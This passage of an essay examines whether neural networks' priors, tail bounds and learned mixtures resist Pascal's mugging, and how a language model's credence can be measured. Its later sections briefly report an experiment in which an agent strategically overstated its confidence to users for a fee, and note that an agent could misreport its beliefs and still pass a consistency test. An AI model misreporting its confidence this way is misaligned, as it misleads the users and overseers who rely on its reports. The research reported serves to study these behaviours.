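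Radó proved that his Busy Beaver function eventually stays above every computable function, as *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) explains. Andreev's threshold does too. For any computable function that shrinks steadily to zero, the universal prior's credence in a payoff above N exceeds the function's value at N for every sufficiently large N.

This gives a short proof of divergence when the payoff is a number and utility U(N) is computable, never decreases and has no upper limit. The function 1/√U(N) shrinks to zero, so the credence in payoffs above N eventually exceeds it. Those payoffs then contribute at least

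U(N) × 1/√U(N) = √U(N)

to expected utility, and √U(N) has no upper limit. Even log log N diverges, although it is only about 5.9 when N is 10^18. De Blanc's theorem covers unbounded computable utilities more generally. Under a network's prior, by contrast, a utility has to outgrow a function like e^(x^(2/l)) before its expectation can diverge.

### After training

These theorems describe networks with random weights. A trained network has one set of weights, so its output for a given input is fixed unless the network adds randomness. The distribution of outputs across training runs need not resemble the prior. *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues, 2026) extends results like Vogel's from finitely many inputs to the network's whole output function on a bounded set of inputs. It describes the same problem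 for training as largely open.

Training can give the weights themselves heavier tails. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) studies stochastic gradient descent on ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The theory predicts that the weights' long-run distribution follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.9. Under that law, the average size of a weight is finite, but the average of its cube is infinite. A statistical test on the simulated weights couldn't rule out a log-normal distribution, under which both averages would be finite. *Compressing Heavy-Tailed Weight Matrices for Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2021) reports theory and experiments that support power-law tails in trained weights, and notes that such tails can arise even when the data are Gaussian.

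Trained transformers also contain a few internal values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) traces how these values grow and shrink during training. Their peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step, so a quarter of the decay would give about twice the peak. Because each block of the network normalises its input, a value can become very large without much effect on what the next block computes. A large value inside a transformer is therefore weak evidence that the model's outputs are large.

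### The largest number a computer can store

The theorems also treat outputs as real numbers of unlimited size, but computers store numbers in formats with a maximum size. The maximum is 65,504 in the usual 16-bit format, half precision, and about 3.4 × 10^38 in the standard 32-bit format. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 versions of openly available models on about 19.5 million tokens of text and recorded the largest internal values. These ranged from 122 in a small Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B, more than ten times the half-precision limit.

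If a network's output is stored in a fixed format, it has finitely many possible values. Every expected utility, including that of e^x, is then finite, provided the utility function gives each stored value a finite utility. Floating-point formats include a special value for infinity, which results when a calculation exceeds the range. An agent that took this value literally as a payoff would have an infinite expected utility because of a numerical error. If utility equals the output, the 32-bit format limits it to 3.4 × 10^38 lives. As with any bounded utility, a single offer could still dominate the expected utility calculation.

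### Writing 3^^^3

A network can refer to a very large number by outputting a small one. Suppose a network's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, and someone rounds each output down and reads it as the number of arrows between two 3s in Knuth's up-arrow notation. An output of 3 or more comes up about once in 740 draws, and it stands for at least 3^^^3. The network's prior is still thin-tailed, and the enormous values come entirely from the notation.

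Language models often use notation. At each step, a model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Writing "3^^^3" takes a few such steps, and none of them requires an unusually large score. If each character were a separate token with a probability of one in ten, adding an arrow would lower the probability by a factor of ten, from one in 100,000 for "3^^^3" to one in a million for "3^^^^3", while increasing the payoff by a vastly larger factor.

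Such a token probability is not necessarily the model's credence in what the text claims. The tail bounds don't limit that credence either. They apply to the size of the numbers a network computes, and a sentence about 3^^^3 lives can be true or false even if the network computes no number near 3^^^3.

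## What training on data does to a network's prior

A language model starts with random parameters, but the probabilities it gives to text depend mostly on its training data. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the log loss, which for each token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token coming next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand.

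### How the data become a prior

Suppose 1% of the bit sequences in a training set are all 1s and the other 99% are fair coin flips. A fair coin produces ten 1s in a row once in 1,024 tries, so about 91% of the sequences that begin with ten 1s are all 1s. The next bit is then a 1 about 96% of the time. A predictor that gives a 1 a probability of 96% has an average log loss of 0.26 bits on that bit. The loss would be 0.31 bits at 99% and 1 bit at 50%.

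A reasoner who starts with a 1% credence in the all-1s hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule gets the same answer. The predictor's 1% comes from the training data, since nobody wrote that number into it. If only one training sequence in a million were all 1s, the best prediction after ten 1s would put the probability of another 1 barely above 50%, and it would take about twenty 1s to make the two hypotheses equally likely.

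Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the general result. If each training sequence comes from a source ν that supplies a share w(ν) of the data, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability that the source produces x. This is the learned mixture. As a sequence unfolds, the ideal predictor shifts its weight towards the sources that have predicted it best. Every other predictor has a higher average loss than ξ, and the difference is the excess loss, η. Li and Teng count it over a whole sequence, not per token.

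The rate of decline α therefore also comes from the data. For an ideal predictor trained on records of promises and their outcomes, α would be 0 if people kept one promise in a million whatever its size, and 1 if the fraction they kept were inversely proportional to the size of the promise. In either case, the records would contain no promises anywhere near as large as 3^^^3, so the predictor would have to extrapolate.

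Filtering the training data changes the prior. Zenil and colleagues write the filter as a weight on each text and show that the ideal predictor reproduces the reweighted data exactly. For example, if a developer discards nine out of ten fantasy stories, the ideal predictor's starting odds that a text is a fantasy story fall by a factor of ten. Log loss does not determine how the texts should be weighted, and it does not favor sources with short programs.

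### Random programs as training data

A developer who wants a network with something like the universal prior can train it on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues were the first to do this, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They built a universal machine called BrainPhoque, a variant of a minimal programming language from 1993. BrainPhoque has seven instructions: two move a pointer along a tape of memory cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, two mark the start and end of a loop, and one prints the current cell's number.

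The researchers generated programs by choosing instructions at random and ran each for 1,000 steps or until it had printed 256 symbols. Each program had 200 memory cells, which counted from 0 to 16 and then wrapped around to 0. The researchers trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, each in three sizes, for 500,000 updates of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all.

Because of these limits, the networks' target was a truncated version of Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this truncated prior approaches the universal one as the limits on steps, program length and output length all go to infinity. At any fixed limits there are finitely many possible outputs, so every expected utility is finite, but a single offer could still dominate the calculation, as with the seven-bit networks.

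For example, let the number 3 stand for the digit 3 and the number 4 for an up-arrow. The ten-instruction program "+++.+...-." then prints "3^^^3". Each instruction has a one-in-seven chance, so this program comes up once in about 280 million draws. Adding another arrow takes one more instruction, so the probability falls by a factor of seven while the payoff rises from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3. α is practically zero along this sequence until the output reaches 256 symbols. Under the truncated prior, every output the machine can print also has a probability of at least 7^(−1,000), or about 10^(−845), because no program runs more than 1,000 instructions. That probability is far too high to offset a payoff of 3^^^3.

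This describes the target, which the networks may not have learned in such detail. The exact program above has a probability of one in 280 million, so it would appear in a run of 64 million sequences only about a fifth of the time, though longer programs with the same output would make that output somewhat more likely to appear.

### How well the networks did

The clearest evidence that networks learn the mixture comes from the same paper's tests on simpler data. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated bit sequences from random trees, in which the last few bits determine the chance that the next bit is a 1. For these sequences, an algorithm called context tree weighting calculates the ideal mixture exactly. The largest transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the algorithm's, and the largest LSTM (a type of recurrent network) came close.

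Nobody can calculate the ideal mixture for BrainPhoque, so the researchers compared the networks' loss with an upper limit on the mixture's loss. They calculated this limit by removing instructions that had no effect from the program behind each sequence and counting those that remained. All the networks had a lower loss than the limit, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But the researchers acknowledge that the limit is loose, so a lower loss doesn't show how close the networks came to the truncated prior. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. After training only on BrainPhoque data, the transformers also did slightly better on 15 separate tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers.

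Transformers with low loss on the training distribution failed on longer sequences. When the researchers tested networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions got much worse soon after symbol 256, the maximum length in training, and their losses were often ten times those of the other networks. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) suggests that the cause may be how these transformers encoded position. They marked each position with a fixed pattern, and the patterns after 256 were new to them.

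Only about one in 5,000 random programs produced an irregular sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a simple model to choose more promising instructions, which raised the share to 2.5%, but they hadn't yet retrained the networks on the new data. They also prove that, under mild conditions, choosing some instructions more often than others still gives a universal prior, but for a different universal computer. A developer who makes the data more interesting this way is therefore also choosing the computer, and that choice can raise or lower the complexity of a particular mugger's claim by hundreds of bits.

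Several of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Algorithmic compression via pretrained neural networks* (Genewein et al., *Entropy*, 2026). According to Li and Teng, the paper presents training on log loss as learning to compress data by approximating a mixture over the processes that could have produced the data. Training is always imperfect, and the paper leaves open what happens in that case.

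### What a small excess loss can hide

Li and Teng answer that question for a predictor ρ with an excess loss of at most η. They measure its error in a particular environment (their word for a source) by squaring the difference between the predicted and the true probability of each symbol and adding up the squares over the whole sequence. For an environment with a share w of the training data, they prove that the total is at most about

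1.1 × (log(1/w) + η/w).

The first term comes from having to infer which environment one is in, and it remains even for the ideal mixture. The second comes from imperfect training.

If the excess loss η is 0.001 bits, which is very small for a whole sequence, and an environment supplies a fraction w = 2^-30 of the training sequences (about one in a billion), then log(1/w) is 30 but η/w is about 1.07 million. The total error is guaranteed to be at most about 21 for the ideal mixture and about 1.2 million for the trained predictor.

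A simple construction shows that errors of this size can occur. Suppose an environment always produces the same infinite sequence, and after some opening stretch, no other source is likely to have produced the same bits. The ideal mixture gives that opening a probability of about 2^(−30). A second predictor matches the mixture except that, after this opening, it gives every bit a probability of one half for the next 1.07 million bits. Each changed prediction raises the loss by at most 1 bit, but only if the opening occurs, so the expected loss under the mixture rises by at most 0.001 bits in total. In the environment itself, the second predictor makes about a million useless predictions of bits that the ideal mixture would have predicted almost perfectly, and each adds 1/2 to the total error.

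Li and Teng show that under the universal prior this happens in infinitely many environments, with an added error of order η × 2^K. For a 400-bit environment and the same η, the error is around 10^117.

A predictor can do badly in a rare environment and still do very well on benchmarks, because benchmarks usually report averages over many tasks. If the test environments come up as often as they did in training, the average added error is at most η × ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69), or 0.0007 in the example.

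### The credences that low loss permits

The same reasoning gives the range of probabilities that a well-trained predictor can assign to one improbable event. Let ε be the probability of the event under the ideal mixture and r its probability under the trained predictor. The disagreement adds at least

ε × log(ε/r) + (1 − ε) × log((1 − ε)/(1 − r))

to the average loss, and exactly this much if the two agree about everything else. The predictor is allowed any r for which the total is at most η.

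If ε is close to zero, only the second part limits how large r can be. Any probability the network assigns to an event that almost never happens is taken from the events that do happen, which adds −log(1 − r) bits to the loss. Setting this equal to η gives a maximum r of 1 − 2^(−η), or about η × ln 2 when η is small.

The first part grows as r shrinks, which limits how low r can go. But its weight is only ε, so r can fall to roughly ε × 2^(−η/ε). The table shows the range for η = 0.001.

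| Probability under the ideal mixture | Lowest allowed | Highest allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.11 |
| 2^(−10), about 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 |
| 2^(−30), about 10^(−9) | about 10^(−323,000) | 0.0007 |
| 2^(−400), about 4 × 10^(−121) | about 10^(−8 × 10^116) | 0.0007 |

Low loss determines the first probability almost exactly and the second to within a factor of a few, but it barely constrains the last two. If five dollars is again worth a thousandth of a life, an agent relying on a predictor at the top of the range for the 400-bit claim should pay for a promise of two lives, while one relying on a predictor at the bottom should refuse even a promise of a googolplex lives. With the ideal mixture, the agent should start paying at about 3 × 10^117 lives.

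A promise of 3^^^3 lives outweighs the alternative even at the bottom of the range. Log loss does therefore create a kind of floor, because it infinitely penalizes giving zero probability to something that can happen. But the floor depends on ε, which is zero if no source in the training data ever produces the event, and the predictor can then give the event zero probability without penalty. The floor also shrinks much faster than the mixture's own probability, so it doesn't preserve α. As promises grow, one predictor's credence could barely change while the credence of another with the same loss collapses.

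The upper limit applies to the probability of an event before the sequence begins. It does not limit the probability Pascal needs, which is that the mugger keeps his promise *given* that he has made it. A mistaken prediction adds to the average loss in proportion to how often the text before it occurs. If one training sequence in 2^30 opens with the mugger's offer, a predictor whose average loss is within 0.001 bits of the minimum can still lose about a million extra bits on what follows the offer. The trained predictor could therefore be practically certain that the mugger is honest when the ideal mixture is practically certain that he is lying.

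### Finite data and deliberate practice

Real training sets are finite, which loosens the constraint further. An environment with a share of 2^(−30) has about a 94% chance of not appearing in 64 million sequences. Li and Teng show that the average excess loss of a predictor trained on finite data can be infinite, because the predictor may give zero probability to something it never saw. In their example, a learner chooses between "always 0" and "1 a quarter of the time" after seeing flips of a fair coin. If every observed flip is 0, it chooses "always 0" and incurs an infinite loss when a 1 appears.

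Language models give every token a positive probability, unless rounding reduces it to zero, because they use the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities. If each token had a probability of at least 10^(−30), any 400-token story would have a probability of at least 10^(−12,000). Like the floor set by the number of parameters in a network, this floor has nothing to do with simplicity and is too high to offset 3^^^3.

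Developers can make a predictor more accurate in rare environments by training it on them. Li and Teng prove that if a family of environments receives a share λ of the training data, the error term for that family is of order η/λ, where η is the excess loss, however rare the family was originally. At a share of 1%, an excess loss of 0.001 bits adds an error of order 0.1 instead of a million. But this also raises the family's prior weight to at least 1%, and the predictor learns how often muggers keep their promises from the added examples, which someone has to write because there are no records of cases involving 3^^^3 lives.

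Another option in their paper is to train on the square of the log loss, or a higher power, which penalizes very low probabilities more severely. Squaring the loss replaces the term η/w with its square root, so 1.07 million becomes about 1,000 if the excess on the new loss is also 0.001. That helps with a one-in-a-billion environment, but for a 400-bit environment the square root is still about 5 × 10^58.

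Something other than the loss must then determine which of the permitted predictors a training run produces. The obvious candidates are the network's design, its bias at initialisation and the path that gradient descent takes. The simplicity bias of random networks might favour a smooth extrapolation from common promises to enormous ones, but no theorem establishes whether that extrapolation would have an α above or below 1.

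### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Young and Witbrock hypothesize, without running experiments, that transformers may approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other known method of sequence prediction. Their main evidence is that neural networks can emulate any program, given enough memory and precision, and that a recurrent network with 1,058 neurons can emulate a universal machine. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which large random networks contain small subnetworks that learn a task well by themselves. On this view, a random network contains rough versions of many programs, and training strengthens the useful ones.

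This would be Solomonoff's mixture only if short programs started with more weight, and the evidence doesn't show that they do. Young and Witbrock suggest mixing programs by averaging the parameters of the networks that emulate them, but averaging parameters is different from averaging predictions. For example, a tiny network that outputs a × b × x returns x when a and b are both 1, and also when both are −1. Averaging the two settings gives a = b = 0, so the resulting network always returns zero. Young and Witbrock recognise a related difficulty, that the averaged network would have to keep track of every program's state in the same neurons.

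They also report evidence against their hypothesis, including the failure on long sequences and the poor results of trained transformers on tasks that need more elaborate memory. One alternative they offer is that transformers resemble a mixture of simpler machines with a fixed number of internal states. That limit could matter a great deal for mathematics, but it would do little to rule out a mugger's claim, because a machine with five states and no other memory can print "3^^^3".

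Wan and Mei start with programs that combine a language model with a compressed text. Each program also includes a random seed for continuing the text. They add up 2^(−length) over all seeds and call the sum the computable prior. It can't exceed Solomonoff's prior, because it counts only some of the programs that produce the text.

The lengths of these programs don't include the model itself, whose seven billion 16-bit parameters take up 112 billion bits. Wan and Mei avoid counting those bits by building the trained model into the universal computer. This is legitimate, since any universal computer will do, but it makes the result much weaker than it sounds. Changing the computer can alter complexities by up to about 112 billion bits, far more than the 400 bits in the mugger's claim.

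Their inequality is also in the wrong direction for the mugging. It shows that a text with a high probability under the language model has a fairly high universal probability. To put a floor under the probability of the mugger's claim, it would have to show the reverse, that a text with a fairly high universal probability also has a fairly high probability under the model. It doesn't, so a model could give his claim one chance in 3^^^3 and still satisfy the inequality.

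Wan and Mei's experiments test practical advice that they draw from the theory. They gave four language models worked examples for three text classification tasks, choosing examples on which the model was either least or most confident of the right answer. The low-confidence examples gave better accuracy in all 12 comparisons. The gain ranged from 0.1 to 13 percentage points, and was largest for a small Qwen model on spam detection. The result is useful, but one would expect hard examples to teach more than easy ones under almost any theory of learning.

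### The case against

Zenil and colleagues deny that training a network to minimize log loss amounts to Solomonoff induction, because the objective never lists programs or weights them by length. The best predictor under log loss reproduces the distribution of its data, which is also why a network trained on a mixture learns that mixture. They allow that a transformer could learn a limited form of Solomonoff induction, but the preference for short programs would have to come from somewhere else, such as the design or the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments fit this account, because their training data, unlike ordinary text, came from random programs run on a universal computer, and those programs supplied the preference.

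One of their experiments is less informative than it looks. They picked 48 targets from 11,250 rules for generating bits. Each predictor saw the first 16 bits of a target's sequence and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer got 54% right, little better than chance, while a mixture that weighted the rules by program length got 65%. But the transformer had trained only on those 16 bits, while the mixture had the full list of rules, including the correct one. A mixture that weighted all the compatible rules equally got 75%, so the experiment doesn't give much support to weighting by program length either.

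Zenil and colleagues' test of 26 language models on digit sequences comes closer to measuring a floor. If a mixture gives a hypothesis a weight of w, its total prediction loss can exceed that hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence. The test used a very simple hypothesis, a predictor that only counts how often each symbol has occurred. A mixture that gave this predictor a weight of 10% would lose at most 3.32 bits more than the predictor itself.

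After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the counting predictor, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128. If the median model were a Bayesian mixture, its weight on this hypothesis would be at most about one in 100 billion, which is very little for a rule that takes one line to write down. For three models, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits over 256 symbols, as it would for a mixture with a weight between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. For others it kept growing, so it did not yet imply a fixed weight. The test used digits in a prompt, not stories about magic powers, but it shows that a short description doesn't reliably give a hypothesis much weight in a language model.

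### Occam's razor in context

Language models can also pick up a rule from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Eric Elmoznino and colleagues, ICML 2025) connects this ability to prequential coding, a compression method in which a sender encodes each observation using a predictor that has learned only from the earlier ones. If the predictor finds a rule that makes all later observations predictable, most of the bits go to encoding the observations before that point. For example, if the first eight observations take 1 bit each and the rest take almost none, learning the rule took about 8 bits.

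The total length of this code equals the next-token loss on the sequence. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore argue that training on log loss reduces both the error on the examples and the complexity of the rule the model infers from them. Their experiments support the argument on small tasks, where transformers trained to predict the next observation generalised better than those trained only to fit the observations already in the prompt.

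This explains how a preference for simplicity can arise without anyone building it in. But "simple" here means quick to learn for a model trained on a particular range of tasks. In the bit-sequence example, the all-1s rule takes about 7 bits to encode if it generates 1% of the data and about 20 if it generates one sequence in a million, although its shortest program is the same in both cases. A rule that never occurred in training may take many bits to encode however short its program is, so this preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee the minimum probability that the mugger's argument needs.

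In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) tested whether language models prefer the rules that a program-length prior would favour. They defined a small universal machine with five kinds of instruction and ran all 86 million valid programs up to 13 instructions long to calculate exactly what a reasoner with a truncated universal prior should predict after each example. They compared these predictions with those of models ranging from 0.8 billion parameters to frontier systems such as GPT-5.6.

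The best models answered 92% of the questions correctly. Yet of the 46 models whose probabilities the researchers could read, 45 were further from the exact predictions than a baseline that gives equal probability to 0, 1 and the end of the output at every step. Accuracy was uncorrelated with closeness to the exact predictions, and larger models were no closer. The models rarely erred towards simplicity. Only 2.8% of their wrong answers matched the reference's most probable answer, while 41% copied an output from one of the examples.

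The prompt said that a fixed program had produced the examples, but it didn't describe the machine or its prior. A gap between the model and the reference could therefore reflect a different prior rather than bad reasoning. Ozelim and Zenil accept this and add that, for programs this short, switching to another universal machine could change complexities by as much as the length of the longest program in the test. The equal-probability baseline is the prior of a machine that can print but has no loops. They conclude that the models' predictions look more like those of a machine without loops, or of simple statistics about recent symbols, than those of a machine with loops.

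Much of the gap also came from the probability the models gave to the output ending. The median model gave a 44% probability to the output ending before its first symbol, which was impossible. The researchers think this may come from chat formatting. When they scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 test runs were still further from the reference than the baseline was.

Another result depends less on the choice of machine. When every example is accurate, more examples can't lower the probability that a Bayesian reasoner gives to the true program, whatever its prior. The reasoner can still drop a correct answer early on, while a wrong program that it considers more probable fits the examples. The reference dropped a correct answer once for every nine it learned and always recovered. The language models dropped one for every two they learned, and of the tasks that a model solved at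 some point, 24% ended with a wrong answer.

Ozelim and Zenil also added up the bits that models lost on the true sequence. A mixture that gives the true program a weight of w can lose at most log(1/w) bits, and the models lost more than 10 bits on 86.7% of about 24,000 sequences. If the models are mixtures, they gave the true programs for those sequences weights below one in a thousand. But the sequences have at most nine symbols, so the same losses could come from either a mixture with small enough weights or a predictor whose total loss has no limit.

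## What counts as a language model's credence

Three numbers could count as a language model's credence in a mugger's claim. The first is the token probability, which the model assigns to the claim as a piece of text. The second is the stated probability, which the model writes when a user asks how likely the claim is. The third is the probability implied by the model's choices, such as whether it pays the mugger.

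Suppose a stranger says, "I have magic powers, and I'll save a billion lives if you give me five dollars." A language model might assign this sentence a token probability of 10^(−15) in the middle of a story about a mugger and 10^(−40) in a bank's annual report, though the claim is no more likely to be true in the story. When a user asks how likely the claim is, the same model might write "0.0001%", or one in a million. Yet if the model controls a wallet, it might refuse to pay. If five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, refusing only makes sense if the model's credence is below 10^(−12), a million times lower than the number it wrote.

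Likely text is often false. Sentences like "The dragon breathed fire" are common in fiction, and a model can predict them easily yet still output "no" when asked whether dragons exist. A popular myth can also be more likely text than its correction. People have written that humans use only ten percent of their brains far more often than they have given an accurate figure, so after the words "humans only use", a good predictor of web text should assign the myth a higher probability.

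A text's token probability also falls as the text gets longer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, calculate that 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. A long true paragraph can therefore have a lower token probability than a short false one, even if each of its words is predictable.

### Are these attributions literally true?

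Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a model is "75% confident", most mean it literally, as a claim about a mental state like a person's degree of belief. The phrase can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed a film, as well as in what the next word will be. Many researchers also want models to be honest, not just to produce useful numbers, and they recognise that a model could produce accurate probabilities by imitating a well-informed person without having any such confidence itself.

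Keeling and Street find it plausible, but not settled, that language models have credences at all. They think the best argument would be that credences explain what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated room. There is some evidence from probes, small networks that researchers train to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, with better than chance accuracy. But the model might represent truth without representing degrees of confidence, or the probe might be detecting something like a desire that happens to correlate with the truth.

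Keeling and Street give a *mentalist* account of credence, on which credences are real states that help to cause behaviour. On the rival *behaviourist* view, which is common in economics, a credence is part of a mathematical summary of an agent's choices. The economist and statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions can be described as maximising expected utility with a unique set of credences. Keeling and Street set the behaviourist view aside because the researchers they discuss don't usually cite consistent choices as evidence.

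The behaviourist view deserves more attention in the case of Pascal's mugging, because the mugger profits if the agent acts as though it multiplied some number by the payoff, whether or not the agent has any mental states. The credence that matters is then that number.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods measure them. The simplest method is to ask the model, but it generates its answer by random sampling, so it might write 95% on one occasion and 70% on another. Averaging many answers would weaken this objection, just as averaging many readings from a noisy thermometer gives a better estimate of the temperature. Keeling and Street consider averaging next.

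In the averaging method, a researcher asks the same question 100 times and counts the answers. The counts depend on two settings the researcher chooses. One is the temperature, T. The model divides its scores by T before turning them into probabilities, which raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T. If the odds of "Yes" against "No" are one to a million at a temperature of 1, they are one to a trillion at 0.5 and one to a thousand at 2.

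Temperature therefore changes the rate of decline α. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the probability of "Yes" is small and falls in proportion to N^(−0.6) as the promised number of lives N grows. At a temperature of 0.5, it falls in proportion to N^(−1.2). By turning down the temperature, a user could move α past the threshold above which a mugger can't win by naming a bigger number.

The other setting is top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability passes a limit and discards the rest. With a limit of 0.95, a model that gives "No" a probability of 96% never answers "Yes". Keeling and Street suggest avoiding both distortions by using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and discarding nothing. They still see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should match credences. Even without distortion, 100 trials are too few to distinguish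 a probability of 10^(−4) from one of 10^(−40).

The third method reads the token probabilities directly, which avoids sampling but requires a rule for converting them into a credence. Suppose a user asks whether the stranger will keep his promise, and the model gives the next token these probabilities: "No" 60%, "Unlikely" 30%, "Yes" 2%, "Certainly" 1%, and irrelevant words 7%. Keeling and Street consider three rules:

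- Taking the probability of "Yes" gives a credence of 2%, but ignores other ways of agreeing.
- Adding "Certainly" gives 3%, but then the credences for and against don't add up to 100%.
- Dividing by the total for clear yes and no answers gives 3/63, or 4.8%, but ignores "Unlikely", which also expresses an opinion.

There is no obvious way to include the answer "Unlikely", because it could mean 20% or one in a googol. The model's probabilities also change when the user rewords the question. This makes a precise value of α hard to defend, since two wordings might give different values. It doesn't show that models lack credences, because people's answers change with wording too.

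One answer to these doubts is to check the numbers against each other and against what models do.

### When stated and token probabilities disagree

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared early OpenAI models' token probabilities with their stated confidence on common and uncommon factual questions. On the uncommon questions, confidence based on token probabilities fell very low, as it should have, while stated confidence remained too high. Measuring α with stated probabilities might therefore give a different result from measuring it with token probabilities.

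A model can also misreport a probability it was given. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told an agent its true chance of success on each task and let it choose whether to report high or low confidence to a user, who decided whether to delegate the task for a fee. The agent reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was low, and on 72% of them in situations where game theory predicts that an agent should always claim high confidence. The mugging offers no fee for a false report, but the experiment shows that incentives can make a model state a probability that differs from the information it has.

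### Do stated probabilities guide decisions?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts to write Python functions. A model earned a dollar for a correct function and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. Each of 512 trials had nine contracts in a row, chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model estimated its chance of success as a percentage.

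The models were overconfident and remained so after repeated failures, but their decisions followed their estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers found the threshold that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

They also calculated a utility function for each model by assuming that it was indifferent between accepting and declining at its threshold. For example, if a model with no profit so far accepts contracts above 60%, losing a dollar must lower its utility 1.5 times as much as winning one raises it. Barkan and colleagues count it as a sign of rationality that all these functions increase with wealth. But with their formula, any thresholds strictly between 0 and 100% produce an increasing function, so all the evidence comes from how well the thresholds fit the models'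 choices. A threshold can also perfectly fit the choices of a model that accepts every contract.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept far fewer contracts, though its stated probabilities fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. An equally possible explanation is that its stated probabilities didn't fully reflect what it had learned from its failures. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Barkan and colleagues infer the model's utility from the same decisions.

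In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's decisions use information that its stated probabilities leave out. Their test works whatever the model's utilities are. They asked for a probability and a diagnosis in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about a patient's illness, then learning the diagnosis as well shouldn't improve a prediction of whether the patient is ill. But if a model states 30% for two groups of patients, diagnoses the disease in only one of them, and that group turns out to be ill more often, then the diagnosis used information that the 30% left out.

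The researchers ran this test on four medical datasets with four model setups: GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations failed, but the amount of missing information was often small. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama. In nine combinations, the models' choices shifted clearly in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. In one they clearly shifted in the wrong direction, and the other six were inconclusive.

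A separate test checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. If a quarter of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 10% chance of disease and non-smokers 2%, it should give a patient whose smoking status it doesn't know 4%. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and models that did well on the decision test didn't always do well on this one. Even passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the beliefs it states. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass the decision test.

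### What happens when the stakes rise

The contracts always had a stake of one dollar, whereas the mugger keeps raising the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes. The models it tested could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 100.

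The models kept answering almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more, although answering was worthwhile only at a confidence of at least 91%. Only 19% of its decisions about whether to answer matched what its stated confidence implied. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

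Wang and colleagues got much better results when a simple program, rather than the model, decided whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with λ/(1 + λ). For GPT-5-nano, this raised the average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero.

The same repair would make a system easier to mug. A model that ignores the size of the stakes can't be swayed by a larger number, even if it does badly on exams. But if a program multiplies the model's stated probability by the payoff, a stated probability of 1% is enough to justify paying five dollars for any promise to save more than a tenth of a life. The stated probability is then the credence that matters, whatever the model would have chosen by itself.

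### Training models to be coherent

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tried to teach this skill to six small models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters. They took ten cases from each of 20 datasets, covering subjects such as finance, medicine and education. In one case, a student has passed none of nine first-year courses, and the model must decide whether to offer support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or 9.1%. With five sets of penalties, eight ways of describing them and two repetitions, the 200 cases produced 16,000 prompts.

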